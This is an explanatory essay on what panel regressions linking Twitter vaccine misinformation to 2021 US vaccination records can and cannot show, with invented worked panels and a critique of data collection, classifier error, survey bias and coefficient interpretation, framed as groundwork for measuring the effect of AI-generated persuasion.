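# Estimating the behavioural effect of AI-generated persuasion from social-media data: what panel regressions on vaccine misinformation can and cannot establish

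## The question and the statistical terms it needs

Vaccine misinformation is false or misleading information about vaccines, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. A good deal of it circulated on social media during the pandemic, and several research groups have tried to find out whether it kept people from getting vaccinated. Most measured how much of it Twitter users in each US state or county posted, then looked for a statistical relation between that amount and vaccination records or survey answers from the same places.

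The practical question in the vaccine studies is whether fewer people in a state get vaccinated when false claims about vaccines spread there. Generative models can now produce persuasive text, images and video in almost any quantity, so a newer question is whether this AI-produced content (content made wholly or mainly by such a model, whoever posts it) changes what people do, and not only what they tell an interviewer. The vaccine studies look like a template for answering it, because both the messages and the behaviour were recorded with a date and a place. How well the template fits depends on a few statistical ideas and on some facts about the vaccination campaign.

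### The campaign of 2021

The United States started vaccinating on 14 December 2020, with far too few doses for everyone. States first offered the vaccine to the people at highest risk, including adults aged 75 and over, and then widened eligibility at their own pace from January 2021 (Diesel, Sterrett and colleagues, 2021, *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage Among Adults*, a report for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention). Every adult was eligible by 19 April, but Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Vermont opened eligibility to all adults only on that day, according to ABC News' *All US adults now eligible for COVID-19 vaccines* (2021).

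KFF, a health-policy research organisation, wrote on 20 April in *Supply vs Demand* (2021) that vaccine demand had greatly exceeded supply for months, and expected supply to overtake demand within two to four weeks. KFF's second *Supply vs Demand* report (2021), of 4 May, found that the rate of first doses had dropped over the latest week in 45 of 51 places (the states plus Washington, D.C.). Diesel and colleagues found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 starting vaccination each week fell from 3.6% to 1.9% between 19 April and 22 May. By then, 57.0% of all adults had received at least one dose.

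So the same dose count means different things at different dates. Low vaccination in a state in February may reflect a shortage of doses, whereas by May it more likely reflects low demand. For this reason, Lyu, Zheng and Luo (2022), in *Misinformation versus Facts*, start their data on 19 April. Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, instead measure uptake in the week of 19–25 March, when supply still fell short. They argue that vaccinations largely tracked demand even then, because states where more survey respondents were unwilling to be vaccinated also gave fewer doses (a correlation of −0.71). This supports their argument, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about half the variation between states, and deliveries and eligibility rules could explain much of the rest.

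The later weeks are also hard to interpret, because a low weekly vaccination count can mean either that people refused or that most of them had already accepted. By 29 April, New Hampshire had given a first dose to 74% of its adults and Alabama to 41%. Most states with high coverage were vaccinating at well above the national rate, but New Hampshire was not, plausibly because it was running out of willing adults.

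### From a post to an injection

For a false claim to prevent a vaccination, someone must first post it and the platform must show it to other people. Some of those people must then believe it, and some of the believers must become less willing to be vaccinated. Finally, some of this last group must skip a dose they would otherwise have taken.

Social-media data cover only the start of this chain. Public posts show who wrote or shared a claim. Pierri and colleagues had only this kind of data, and they state that they measured sharing by a subset of users, not what people in a region saw. Exposure is harder to measure because usually only the platform has the view counts. Facebook supplied them for a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, which MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes. Neither posts nor view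 counts reliably show belief or intention, so researchers have to ask people. The act itself appears in official vaccination records. A regression of vaccinations on posts therefore relates the first step in the chain to the last without measuring the steps between them.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. Few of the studies it draws on measured real behaviour. An experiment in which a post changes beliefs therefore tells us rather little about whether people get vaccinated.

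Showing that false claims change beliefs, and separately that beliefs change behaviour, does not establish that false claims change behaviour. *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, EGAP's guide for people who run field experiments, explains that A may cause B on average, and B may cause C on average, without A causing C, because different people may respond at each step. Suppose false claims mainly strengthen the beliefs of people who would never have gone to a clinic, while a change of belief mainly alters the behaviour of undecided people, who rarely see such claims. Both links would then hold on average, even though hardly anyone would miss a dose because of a post.

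### False, hostile or merely discouraging

Researchers have also counted different kinds of content under similar names. Misinformation, in the narrow sense, means false claims. Anti-vaccine content argues against vaccination, and some of it is accurate. A truthful report of a death shortly after a vaccination may discourage readers from getting vaccinated even if it makes no argument.

The best-known case is a *Chicago Tribune* story about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Van der Linden and colleagues note that the headline, though not false, implied a cause for which there was no evidence at the time. They count it as misinformation because their definition includes misleading material, but a fact-checker looking for false statements might well pass it. The story drew 54.9 million views on Facebook, more than six times as many as all the vaccine links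 flagged by fact-checkers combined.

To compare flagged misinformation with unflagged but sceptical content, Allen, Watts and Rand tested 130 headlines on survey participants, used the results to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 links, and weighted each prediction by the link's views. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged misinformation was predicted to lower the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and unflagged but sceptical content by 2.28 points. Flagged items had a larger effect per view, but far fewer people saw them. Although these figures are predicted changes in intention, not measured changes in vaccination, a 46-fold gap is large enough to matter when deciding which content to count.

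The state and county studies count different kinds of content. Pierri and colleagues count tweets that link to low-credibility websites, which would leave out a mainstream newspaper's story, however much it discouraged vaccination. (On Facebook, low-credibility domains received only 5.1% of the views in the data Allen and colleagues used.) Lyu and colleagues put fake news, conspiracy theories, unreliable content and extreme bias into one category, and count links to 77 traditional news outlets separately. Vaccination rates had no significant relation to the fake-news category but a negative one to the traditional outlets. Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden, in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024), count antivaccine tweets and conclude that exposure to them reduced uptake. Their conclusion and the lack of a significant relation for fake news could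 both be right, because they concern different content.

### A small invented panel

A panel is a dataset that records the same units at several points in time. In the invented panel below, exposure is the number of false vaccine claims the average resident saw each week, and uptake is the number of first doses per 1,000 residents.

| State | Week | Exposure | Uptake | Republican vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
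| A | 1 | 1 | 34 | 40 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 29 | 40 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 27 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 24 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 25 | 50 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 23 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 18 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 16 | 60 |

The basic panel equation for such data is:

uptake(s,t) = a + b × exposure(s,t) + controls + error(s,t)

Here *s* stands for the state and *t* for the week, so uptake(A,1) is 34. The intercept *a* is the predicted uptake when exposure and all the controls are zero. The **coefficient** *b* is the change in predicted uptake for each additional unit of exposure. Controls are other measured characteristics, each with its own coefficient, and the error is the difference between actual and predicted uptake.

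Ordinary least squares, the usual method, picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Without the controls, it gives *a* = 34.4 and *b* = −2.6 for these nine rows, so one more false claim seen per resident goes with 2.6 fewer first doses per 1,000 residents. For state A in week 1, the prediction is 34.4 − 2.6 = 31.8, and the error is 2.2.

The **standard error** is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance alone. The textbook formula, which treats the nine rows as independent, gives 0.48 for *b*. A common rule of thumb takes two standard errors either side of the estimate as the plausible range, here about −3.6 to −1.6, though it should be wider with so few rows. Lyu and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.34 for fake news with a standard error of 0.59, which gives a range of roughly −1.5 to 0.8. That range includes both zero and a fall larger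 than the −0.96 they report for fact-based news, so the lack of a significant relationship is not evidence that fake news has no effect.

The more Republican a state in the table (last column), the higher its exposure and the lower its uptake. If political leaning affects both, it is a **confounder**, meaning that it produces an association between exposure and uptake even where neither affects the other. The real data had this pattern. *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021) reports a correlation of −0.731 across states between the share of people vaccinated and the rate of unreliable links, with Republican-leaning states having lower vaccination and more misinformation.

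A **control** is a measured characteristic that the researcher enters in the equation so as to compare like with like. With vote share as a control, the coefficient on exposure in the invented panel shrinks from −2.6 to −1.0. A state **fixed effect** is a separate intercept for each state in place of the single *a*. It removes everything about a state that stays constant, measured or not, so that the estimate rests only on how each state departs from its own average. That also gives −1.0, with a standard error of 1.0, and the plausible range now includes zero. (Weeks can have their own intercepts too, which take out movements common to all states, such as the fall in average uptake from 26 to 22 in the table.)

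The two methods give the same estimate here only because the invented vote share accounts for every lasting difference between the states. Real states differ in many ways that nobody has measured, so the choice between state controls and state fixed effects can change the estimate.

### What would have happened otherwise

None of these coefficients is yet a **causal effect**, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. For a state in May 2021, it is the difference between the number of doses residents took and the number they would have taken in the same weeks had they not seen the false claims. Nobody can observe the second number, so the regression uses other states, or other weeks in the same state, as a substitute.

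An example in *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, shows how badly such a substitute can mislead. They imagine 20 Greek gods for whom we know the outcome both with and without a heart transplant, which is impossible in practice. Ten would die whether all of them or none of them had a transplant, so the average causal effect is zero. But in the data an observer would have, 7 of the 13 who received a transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not. Such a gap could arise simply because the sicker gods got the transplants.

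Random assignment solves the problem. If treatment is assigned by coin flip, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance apart from the treatment, so each group shows what would have happened to the other. States' exposure to false claims about vaccines was not randomly assigned. Some of the factors that influenced exposure may also have affected uptake, and controls account only for the factors that researchers thought of and could measure.

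State fixed effects go further, but Scott Cunningham describes two problems they do not solve in *Causal Panel Designs*, a chapter of his econometrics textbook. The outcome may affect the supposed cause, and confounders may change over time. Both could happen here. People who already refuse vaccination are probably more likely to post against it, as Pierri and colleagues acknowledge. An accurate news report about a side effect could also set off a burst of false posts and put people off vaccination in the same week. Pierri and colleagues conclude that their analyses alone do not show causation. Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden do claim a causal effect, based on an epidemic model to which they added groups of vaccinated and hesitant people. The missing comparison is still unobserved, so their causal claim depends on the model's assumptions about how hesitancy arises and spreads.

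Because people talk to each other, one person's decision may also depend on what a friend saw, and posts cross state lines. Hernán and Robins call this interference. When it occurs, the effect of exposure on one person or state has no single value until we specify what the others were exposed to.

A causal question must also specify an alternative. Hernán and Robins point out that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until someone specifies a dose, a duration and what the patient would take instead. For false claims about vaccines, the natural alternative is that people do not see them. For AI-produced claims, there are at least two alternatives: people see no such claim, or they see a similar one written by a human. If humans would otherwise have filled the same feeds with equally persuasive falsehoods, AI-produced content could have a large effect by the first comparison and none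 by the second. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study aims to estimate, including the comparison, its **estimand**. Researchers have to choose it before they decide what exposure to measure.

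## Building the data: posts, places and vaccination records

The state and county studies had no record of what people saw, so the researchers built a substitute measure of exposure from public posts. They collected tweets about vaccines, picked out the false or hostile ones, worked out where the writers lived and reduced the result to one number per place and day. Vaccination counts came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and data on hesitancy came from a survey of Facebook users. Every step introduces errors, and those that differ from state to state distort a regression most.

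### Collecting the tweets

In 2021 researchers had free access to Twitter's API, an interface through which programs request data. Its streaming version delivered public tweets containing chosen words as people posted them. Lyu and colleagues collected tweets containing general terms such as "vaccine" and "immunization", or misspellings such as "vacinne", and removed those that were only about other vaccines, such as the flu shot. Pierri and colleagues used 55 million tweets from a similar stream, which ran from 4 January to 25 March.

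General search terms collect all kinds of posts about vaccines, which researchers then have to sort. Muric, Wu and Ferrara (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy on Social Media*, searched for hostile tweets from the start. They began with a few hashtags that firm opponents used, such as #vaccineskill, collected tweets for a day, and checked by hand the other words that appeared alongside them. After several rounds they had about 60 keywords. This "snowball" method finds slang that researchers might not think of, but it also picks up phrases like "parentalrights" and "mybodymychoice", which people also use in arguments unrelated to vaccines.

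The team also did not start tracking more than twenty of its keywords until 30 December 2020. A raw count of the collected posts would therefore jump on that date even if nobody had posted more. Time effects would remove the jump only if the new keywords were equally popular in every state, so it is safer to fix the list in advance or drop the late additions.

### Judging a tweet by its link or by its words

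Lyu and colleagues and Pierri and colleagues both judged tweets by the websites they linked to. A program opens each shortened link, reads off the domain name and looks it up in a list. Lyu and colleagues used 1,125 domains that the *Columbia Journalism Review* had merged from the lists of several fact-checking groups. The method assumes that people who link to a site agree with it. To test this, the team read 100 tweets from the fake-news group and 100 from the traditional-news group, and found none that contradicted the assumption. (With 100 clean tweets, a true rate of up to about 3% remains possible.)

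A domain list, though, rates publishers rather than individual claims. Pierri and colleagues acknowledge that many low-credibility sites publish true stories alongside false ones. Domain lists also miss false claims posted without a link, which is a bigger gap. Of the nearly four million tweets that Lyu and colleagues collected, 26,998 (0.7%) linked to a fake-news domain and 456,061 (11%) to a traditional outlet. The study put the remaining 88% in a category called "others", whatever their content.

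The 26,998 tweets average about seven per state per day over 50 states and 73 days. The state with the fewest tweets had 2,796 in the whole period. If its share of fake news matched the national one, it had about one fake-news tweet every four days, and its daily exposure figure is mostly noise.

A text classifier avoids this shortage because it uses the tweet's own text. For *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden further trained a pre-trained language model on 6,200 tweets hand-labelled as "antivaccine" or "other". The model flagged 2.2 million of 26 million tweets, or about 8%, as antivaccine. This share is only loosely comparable with the 0.7%, since the periods differ and antivaccine opinion is a wider category than links to bad websites, but the classifier clearly gives researchers far more tweets to study.

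It also makes more mistakes. **Precision** is the share of flagged tweets that really are antivaccine, and **recall** (also called sensitivity) is the share of antivaccine tweets that the classifier flags. The **F1 score** combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 900 tweets kept out of training, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.74. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and drops towards 0 if either precision or recall is poor. The two scores imply about 54 errors and 77 correctly flagged tweets. If the errors split evenly, the classifier missed 27 antivaccine tweets and wrongly flagged 27 others, so precision and recall were both 77/104, or 0.74, and roughly one flagged tweet in four was a false alarm. Accuracy was much higher than F1 because few of the tweets were antivaccine. A program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of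 0.88 on the same tweets and an F1 of zero.

Even 0.74 may be too high. With only 900 test tweets, the margin is ±0.07, and the team discarded every tweet on which its two annotators disagreed. A classifier probably gets such ambiguous tweets wrong most often.

Such errors distort comparisons between states. With the even split above, the classifier finds 74% of antivaccine tweets and wrongly flags about 3.4% of the rest. A state where 5% of tweets are antivaccine would then show 6.9%, and a state where 10% are would show 10.5%. The order is right, but a real gap of 5 points has shrunk to 3.5, so a regression would overstate the effect of each point. The problem is worse when the error rates vary. If news of a side effect in one state sets off thousands of worried but accurate tweets, and the classifier labels many of them antivaccine, that state's measured exposure rises even though its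 actual exposure has not.

Text methods also have to distinguish a claim from its denial. "The vaccine does not contain a microchip" shares nearly all its words with the false claim it denies. *Identifying the Adoption or Rejection of Misinformation Targeting COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) describes a dataset made for this problem, in which annotators matched tweets to 17 known false claims and marked whether each tweet agreed, disagreed or took no stance. Neither a tweet's links nor its stance shows whether a person or a model wrote it. Determining that requires a detector, which adds its own errors.

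### Placing users on the map

Most tweets carry no coordinates, so Pierri et al. and Bollenbacher et al. used Carmen, a program that searches a tweet's metadata, the user's profile and the text of posts for a location. Muric et al. matched the location in the user's profile to a state.

Much of the data is lost when researchers match tweets to places. Bollenbacher and colleagues could place only about 10% of their tweets in a county. Pierri and colleagues placed 1.67 million users in a state, and these users had written 11 million of the 55 million tweets. The researchers could place only 1.15 million users in a county. They then kept only counties with at least 100 located accounts and 100 survey respondents, which left 548 of the roughly 3,100 US counties.

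The missing users are probably not a random sample, so losing them can bias the estimates as well as make them less precise. Rural counties with few Twitter users fall below the threshold first, so the county results mostly reflect populous places. People who name their town in a profile may post differently from people who leave the field blank or enter a joke. Some of those who name a town will also have moved away since. A state-level study keeps more of the users and avoids the smallest samples, but it has only 50 places to compare.

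### One number per state and day

The same tweets can give very different numbers. Imagine a state with 100 located users. Ninety post one vaccine tweet each, with no bad links. Nine post ten tweets each, one of them with a bad link. The last user posts 100 tweets, all with bad links.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets with a bad link | 109 of 280 | 39% |
| Share of users who posted at least one | 10 of 100 | 10% |
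| Average of each user's own share | (9 × 10% + 100%) / 100 | 1.9% |

Lyu and colleagues used the share of users, while Pierri and colleagues averaged each user's own share. Bollenbacher and colleagues counted antivaccine tweets relative to population and adjusted the counts using data on who retweets whom. A "one-point increase in misinformation" therefore means something different in each study, so the coefficients are not directly comparable.

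Counting tweets gives great weight to a few busy accounts. Muric and colleagues saw a large spike in late November 2020 that came from a small number of accounts, not from any event. Bollenbacher and colleagues kept automated accounts in their data because people read those too. This makes sense for measuring exposure, although the home town in a bot's profile is poor evidence of where its readers live.

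The daily number of newly vaccinated people usually peaked on Thursdays or Fridays and dropped at weekends, so Lyu and colleagues replaced each daily value with a seven-day average and did the same for the Twitter series. This removes the weekly cycle, but neighbouring values now share six of their seven days. The 73 days therefore contain only about ten separate weeks of information, which matters a good deal for the standard errors. Bollenbacher and colleagues instead kept every eighth day, which gave them 24 dates.

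### Few posters, many readers

Suppose two states, North and South, have 100,000 Twitter users each. In North, 1,000 users post a false claim, and each post reaches 20 people in the state. In South, ten well-known users post one, and each post reaches 50,000 people there. The sharing rate is 1% in North and 0.01% in South, but the average user sees 0.2 false claims in North and five in South. If false claims do put people off vaccination, uptake falls more in South, and a regression of uptake on sharing rates would make misinformation appear to raise uptake.

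The case is extreme, but a milder version seems to occur in the real data. Lyu and colleagues found that users who shared only traditional news had more followers than users who shared only fake news. A one-point rise in the percentage of users sharing traditional news therefore probably reached more people than the same rise for fake news. This difference in reach could help explain why only traditional news was significantly related to vaccination in their study.

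Weighting each post by its author's followers would help, but platforms also show people posts from accounts they do not follow. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran a test account on Instagram and found that 11% of the posts recommended to it came from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers.

There is still a reasonable case for using sharing to measure exposure, because people can share only what they have seen, and where many people share a claim, many others have probably seen it too. If sharing equalled exposure plus random error, the main problem would be a coefficient too close to zero. But in the invented example, the error depends on how prominent the posters are, which can bias the coefficient in either direction. None of the three teams had view counts, so none could tell which kind of error its data contained.

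### What the vaccination records leave out

Official vaccination records can misstate how many doses were given on a particular day. When a county or state reports late, the CDC repeats the last known cumulative total until new figures arrive. A county that gives 100 doses a day but reports every fourth day therefore appears to give none for three days and 400 on the fourth.

Random errors in the outcome make a regression less precise but don't bias its coefficient. Reporting delays, however, may not be random. Antivaccine tweets rose around 4 July 2021, a holiday when clinics probably closed and reports probably ran late. Recorded vaccinations could then dip just as exposure rose, even if exposure had no effect on vaccination.

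The CDC had no county vaccination figures for Texas until 22 October 2021. Bollenbacher and colleagues, whose study ended in August, had to leave out the whole state, which has about 9% of the US population. A state-level panel avoids this problem.

Studies also define uptake differently. Lyu and colleagues counted people newly vaccinated with at least one dose, while Pierri and colleagues counted vaccinations per day, which seems to include second doses. Someone who got a second dose in late March had made the main decision weeks earlier, before seeing that month's tweets.

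### What the Facebook survey got wrong

Pierri and colleagues took their measure of hesitancy from a survey that Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook. The survey went to a random sample of Facebook users every day and drew about 250,000 responses a week in the United States. Respondents were counted as hesitant if they had not been vaccinated and would not "definitely or probably" accept a vaccine if offered one that day.

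There is no official record of hesitancy to check the survey against, but it also asked whether people had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared those answers with the CDC's figures and found that by May 2021 the survey overestimated first-dose uptake among adults by 17 percentage points. A truly random sample of 250,000 would have been within about 0.2 points, so the survey's size made a wrong estimate look precise. Facebook users who answer surveys were evidently keener on vaccination than other Americans, or less truthful about whether they had been vaccinated, so the survey may well have understated hesitancy too.

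A panel regression can tolerate a survey that is wrong by the same amount everywhere, provided it ranks the states correctly. In late March, the survey's ranking of states by uptake agreed only weakly with the CDC's. An early version of the paper by Bradley and colleagues reported a Kendall correlation of 0.26 between the two, which means the survey put about 63% of pairs of states in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

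Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied on behalf of the survey, which they helped to design and run. They accept that it overestimated uptake, but argue that any survey would have struggled to rank the states in March because they had vaccinated similar shares of their people. In their simulations, even a perfectly random sample of 20,000 people barely reached a correlation of 0.5. By early May, when vaccination rates differed more between states, the survey reached 0.8, which means it ranked about 90% of pairs correctly. This is a good defence of the survey, but it does not make the March data any better. By the same simulations, the 250,000 answers ranked the states about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 would have.

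Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that a stable bias cancels out in changes over time, and they show that the survey followed the CDC's curve closely within each state. The close match is weak evidence, because the vaccinated share of a population hardly ever falls, so two such curves will almost automatically rank the days in the same order. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey overstated how fast uptake rose, so its bias was growing. Even state fixed effects and time effects together would not remove differences between states in how fast the bias grew.

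Pierri and colleagues used hesitancy data that end on 25 March, before the survey ranked states well by uptake. However, hesitancy had a correlation of −0.71 with doses given, which suggests that the survey separated willing from unwilling states to some extent, even if its levels were inaccurate.

### Collecting such data today

Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X then sold access at flat rates of $200 or $5,000 before it switched to charging by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Charges apply to every post delivered, including posts from the stream, according to X's page *How billing works*. TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026*,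 a guide from a company that sells its own API, gives the price as $0.005 per post. At that rate, the 55 million tweets used in the study by Pierri and colleagues would cost $275,000.

X also caps pay-per-use customers at 2 million posts a month. At that rate, the original 55 million tweets, which took less than three months to collect, would take more than two years. Only X's enterprise contracts, with individually negotiated prices, allow more. Researchers must apply to use the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API, and both tools have limits, which Bekavac and Mayer list.

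| Route | Limit | Time needed for 55 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| X, pay-per-use | 2 million posts a month | about 28 months |
| Meta Content Library | 500,000 records a week | about 25 months |
| TikTok Research API | 100,000 records a day | about 18 months |

No one can fully rebuild the 2021 tweet collections. Twitter's terms allowed Pierri and colleagues and Muric and colleagues to publish only the tweet IDs, so other researchers must fetch the text again from X, where deleted tweets are no longer available. Pierri and colleagues also published their state and county averages, which are enough to rerun their regressions but not to sort the tweets again with a different domain list or search them for AI-generated text.

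New datasets collected through the platforms' research tools may miss many of the posts users see. Bekavac and Mayer used test accounts to browse TikTok and Instagram around elections in 2024 and 2025, saved more than 4,000 recommended posts, and then searched for them with the official tools. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. Instagram's coverage has probably improved, because Meta excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers for much of that time and has since lowered the threshold to 100.

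Deleted posts are harder to correct for. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and at the last check only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Many of the missing posts had been played more than 100,000 times. If moderators remove false health claims at a similar rate, a researcher who collects posts late will record little exposure in places where people saw many such claims. Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that have disappeared, so a second team cannot check the first team's count.

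One advantage of the new tools over the old Twitter stream is that they supply view counts, although TikTok's can be up to ten days out of date. These counts are totals, so they don't show which states the viewers live in. Bekavac and Mayer also found that Instagram sends users' browsers data fields that seem to mark AI-generated content, but the research tool omits them. Meta's contract forbids researchers to link its data with outside data without written approval, so a study of posts and vaccinations would need that approval. TikTok's contract bans such links at the level of users or devices, so linking state averages might be acceptable.

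Researchers can also request data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has required large platforms to give them access to public data since 2023. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that X now gives researchers free access only for cases under this act. Platforms have delayed or refused many requests, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers sufficient access. In July 2026 it accepted a plan under which X will provide public data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it themselves (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators that the Commission consulted judged the plan insufficient. X has until January 2027 to carry it out.

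Researchers can also request data that are not public, through a portal that opened in October 2025. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026. The most useful data to request would be records of which posts a platform showed to people in which region, because a study could then measure exposure itself instead of sharing. However, *Puppets or partners?* points out that the rules do not settle which categories of data platforms must hand over. The act covers research on risks within the EU, so a study of vaccination in US states may not qualify, while a panel of European regions would have a much better claim.

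## Choosing the regression: state controls or state fixed effects

Vaccine uptake and exposure can vary persistently between states, such as Alabama and Vermont, and within a state over time, such as in Alabama from April to May. The researcher's choice of intercepts determines whether the regression of uptake on exposure uses both kinds of variation or only one. This choice can reverse the sign of the coefficient.

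With state controls, researchers use the basic panel equation:

uptake(s,t) = a + b × exposure(s,t) + c × controls(s) + error(s,t)

The coefficient *b* then reflects changes over time and also any lasting gap between states that the controls fail to explain. With state fixed effects, each state gets its own intercept, a(s):

uptake(s,t) = a(s) + b × exposure(s,t) + error(s,t)

Controls that never change during the study, such as the 2020 vote share, drop out, because a(s) already contains whatever they do to uptake. Now *b* depends only on whether a state vaccinates fewer people in the weeks when its exposure is above its own average. Adding time effects gives each week an intercept as well, d(t):

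uptake(s,t) = a(s) + d(t) + b × exposure(s,t) + error(s,t)

This equation removes national movements, so *b* depends on whether uptake falls behind in the states where exposure has risen more than elsewhere.

The invented panel below has four states and two weeks, with exposure and uptake in the same units as in the earlier one.

| State | College graduates (%) | Exposure, week 1 | Exposure, week 2 | Uptake, week 1 | Uptake, week 2 |
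|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 34 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 8 | 21 | 23 |
| C | 35 | 2 | 3 | 35 | 39 |
| D | 35 | 6 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

The first equation, which controls for the share of graduates, gives *b* = −1.5. It mostly compares A with B and C with D, since A and B have equal shares of graduates, as do C and D. On average, B's residents saw five more false claims a week than A's, and they took ten fewer doses per 1,000. The gap between C and D is the same.

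State fixed effects turn the coefficient *b* positive, to +1.0. Exposure and uptake both rose in every state from the first week to the second, and exposure is the only variable in the equation that can account for the rise in uptake. With time effects added, *b* is −1.0. Exposure rose by one claim in A and C and by three in B and D. Uptake rose by four doses in A and C but by only two in B and D, so two extra claims went with a rise in uptake that was two doses smaller.

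The right coefficient depends on what produced the data. If the government delivered more vaccine everywhere in week 2, just as people were talking more about vaccines, the +1.0 reflects the extra supply, not persuasion. If residents of B and D have distrusted doctors for decades, they may both avoid the vaccine and follow accounts that post false claims, in which case the −1.5 includes the effect of that distrust. The third equation corrects for both problems, but it would still be biased if, say, a storm closed clinics in B and D in week 2 and kept people at home reading their phones.

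### The regression behind the Twitter result

Lyu and colleagues used state controls in a Fama-MacBeth regression, which fits a separate equation across the states for each day and then averages the daily coefficients. They chose it because most of their series drifted over the study period, and two drifting series can look related when they have no connection. Vaccination was falling throughout, and comparing states only with other states on the same day removes a decline they all share.

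A Fama-MacBeth regression doesn't remove lasting differences between states. In the invented panel, with the same control, it gives −2.25 in the first week and −1.83 in the second, an average of about −2.0. That is twice the estimate from the equation with both kinds of intercept, because every daily regression contains the same unexplained gap between states A and B.

The outcome was the number of newly vaccinated people per hundred residents per day, and the two exposure variables were the shares of users linking to fake-news sites and to traditional outlets. The team used census data on each state's sex, age and racial composition, share of people with a bachelor's degree, labour-force participation, income per head and urban share. They also included Biden's vote share and the daily numbers of new cases and deaths.

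That makes 15 coefficients and an intercept to estimate from roughly 50 states, or about three states per estimate. Having 73 days of data helps less than it seems to, because the census figures and the vote share do not change from day to day.

The control coefficients suggest that the estimates could be sensitive to the choice of controls. A graduate share ten percentage points higher is associated with 0.056 more newly vaccinated people per hundred per day, but $10,000 more income per head is associated with 0.039 fewer. Since states with more graduates also tend to be richer, the opposite signs may mean that each coefficient depends heavily on whether the other control is included. The coefficients on news could be just as sensitive. Reporting estimates with fewer controls alongside the full version would have shown whether they were.

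For fact-based news Lyu and colleagues give two results: −0.96 with a standard error of 0.27 in their table, and −0.87 with a standard error of 0.25 in the text and the abstract. The simplest explanation is that the table and the text come from different runs of the regression. Both coefficients are about three and a half standard errors from zero, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, but anyone who wants to reuse the number has to choose between them without knowing how the runs differed. (Whether either standard error is right is a separate problem.)

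### A coefficient too large to be true

Lyu and colleagues write that a one percent increase in fact-related users is associated with 0.87 fewer newly vaccinated people per hundred per day. If this means one percentage point, it cannot be right. Around 19 April, 3.6% of adults aged 18 to 29 were starting vaccination each week, or about 0.5 per hundred per day. One extra percentage point of people sharing newspaper links would therefore have made the vaccination rate negative. Over the 73 days of the study, the shortfall would have been 64 people per hundred.

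The likely cause is that the team entered the shares of users as fractions from 0 to 1, since the table seems to mix fractions and percentages. The coefficient on the Black share of the population is −0.23. If that share were a percentage, a state that is 30% Black would vaccinate 6.9 fewer people per hundred per day than a state with no Black residents, which is absurd. If it were a fraction, the difference would be 0.07. The coefficient on Biden's share is only 0.0053, which makes sense for a percentage because ten points more for Biden would go with 0.05 more people vaccinated per hundred per day.

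On that reading, one more percentage point of users sharing fact-based news is associated with 0.0087 fewer newly vaccinated people per hundred per day (0.0096 according to the table). This is a little under 2% of the daily rate in late April, a plausible size for an association. The published sentence overstates it a hundredfold. A researcher can quickly check for such errors by multiplying the coefficient by a realistic change in exposure and comparing the result with the average outcome.

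### What the null result leaves open

The fake-news coefficient is −0.34 (standard error 0.59), with a 95% interval from −1.50 to 0.82. With the shares expressed as fractions, a one-percentage-point increase in users sharing fake news could be associated with anything from 0.015 fewer to 0.008 more newly vaccinated people per hundred per day. That is between 3% fewer and nearly 2% more than a daily rate of 0.5 per hundred.

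Fake-news sharing was rare, however, which limits its total estimated effect. If the share of users who posted fake news was close to the share of tweets that linked to fake-news sites (0.7%), removing every such link would have raised daily vaccinations by only about 2%, even at the pessimistic end of the interval. That would be fairly reassuring if the regression had measured exposure well and compared like with like. But links shared on Twitter may be a poor guide to all the false claims that a state's residents saw, in which case we can learn little about the effect of those claims from the coefficient.

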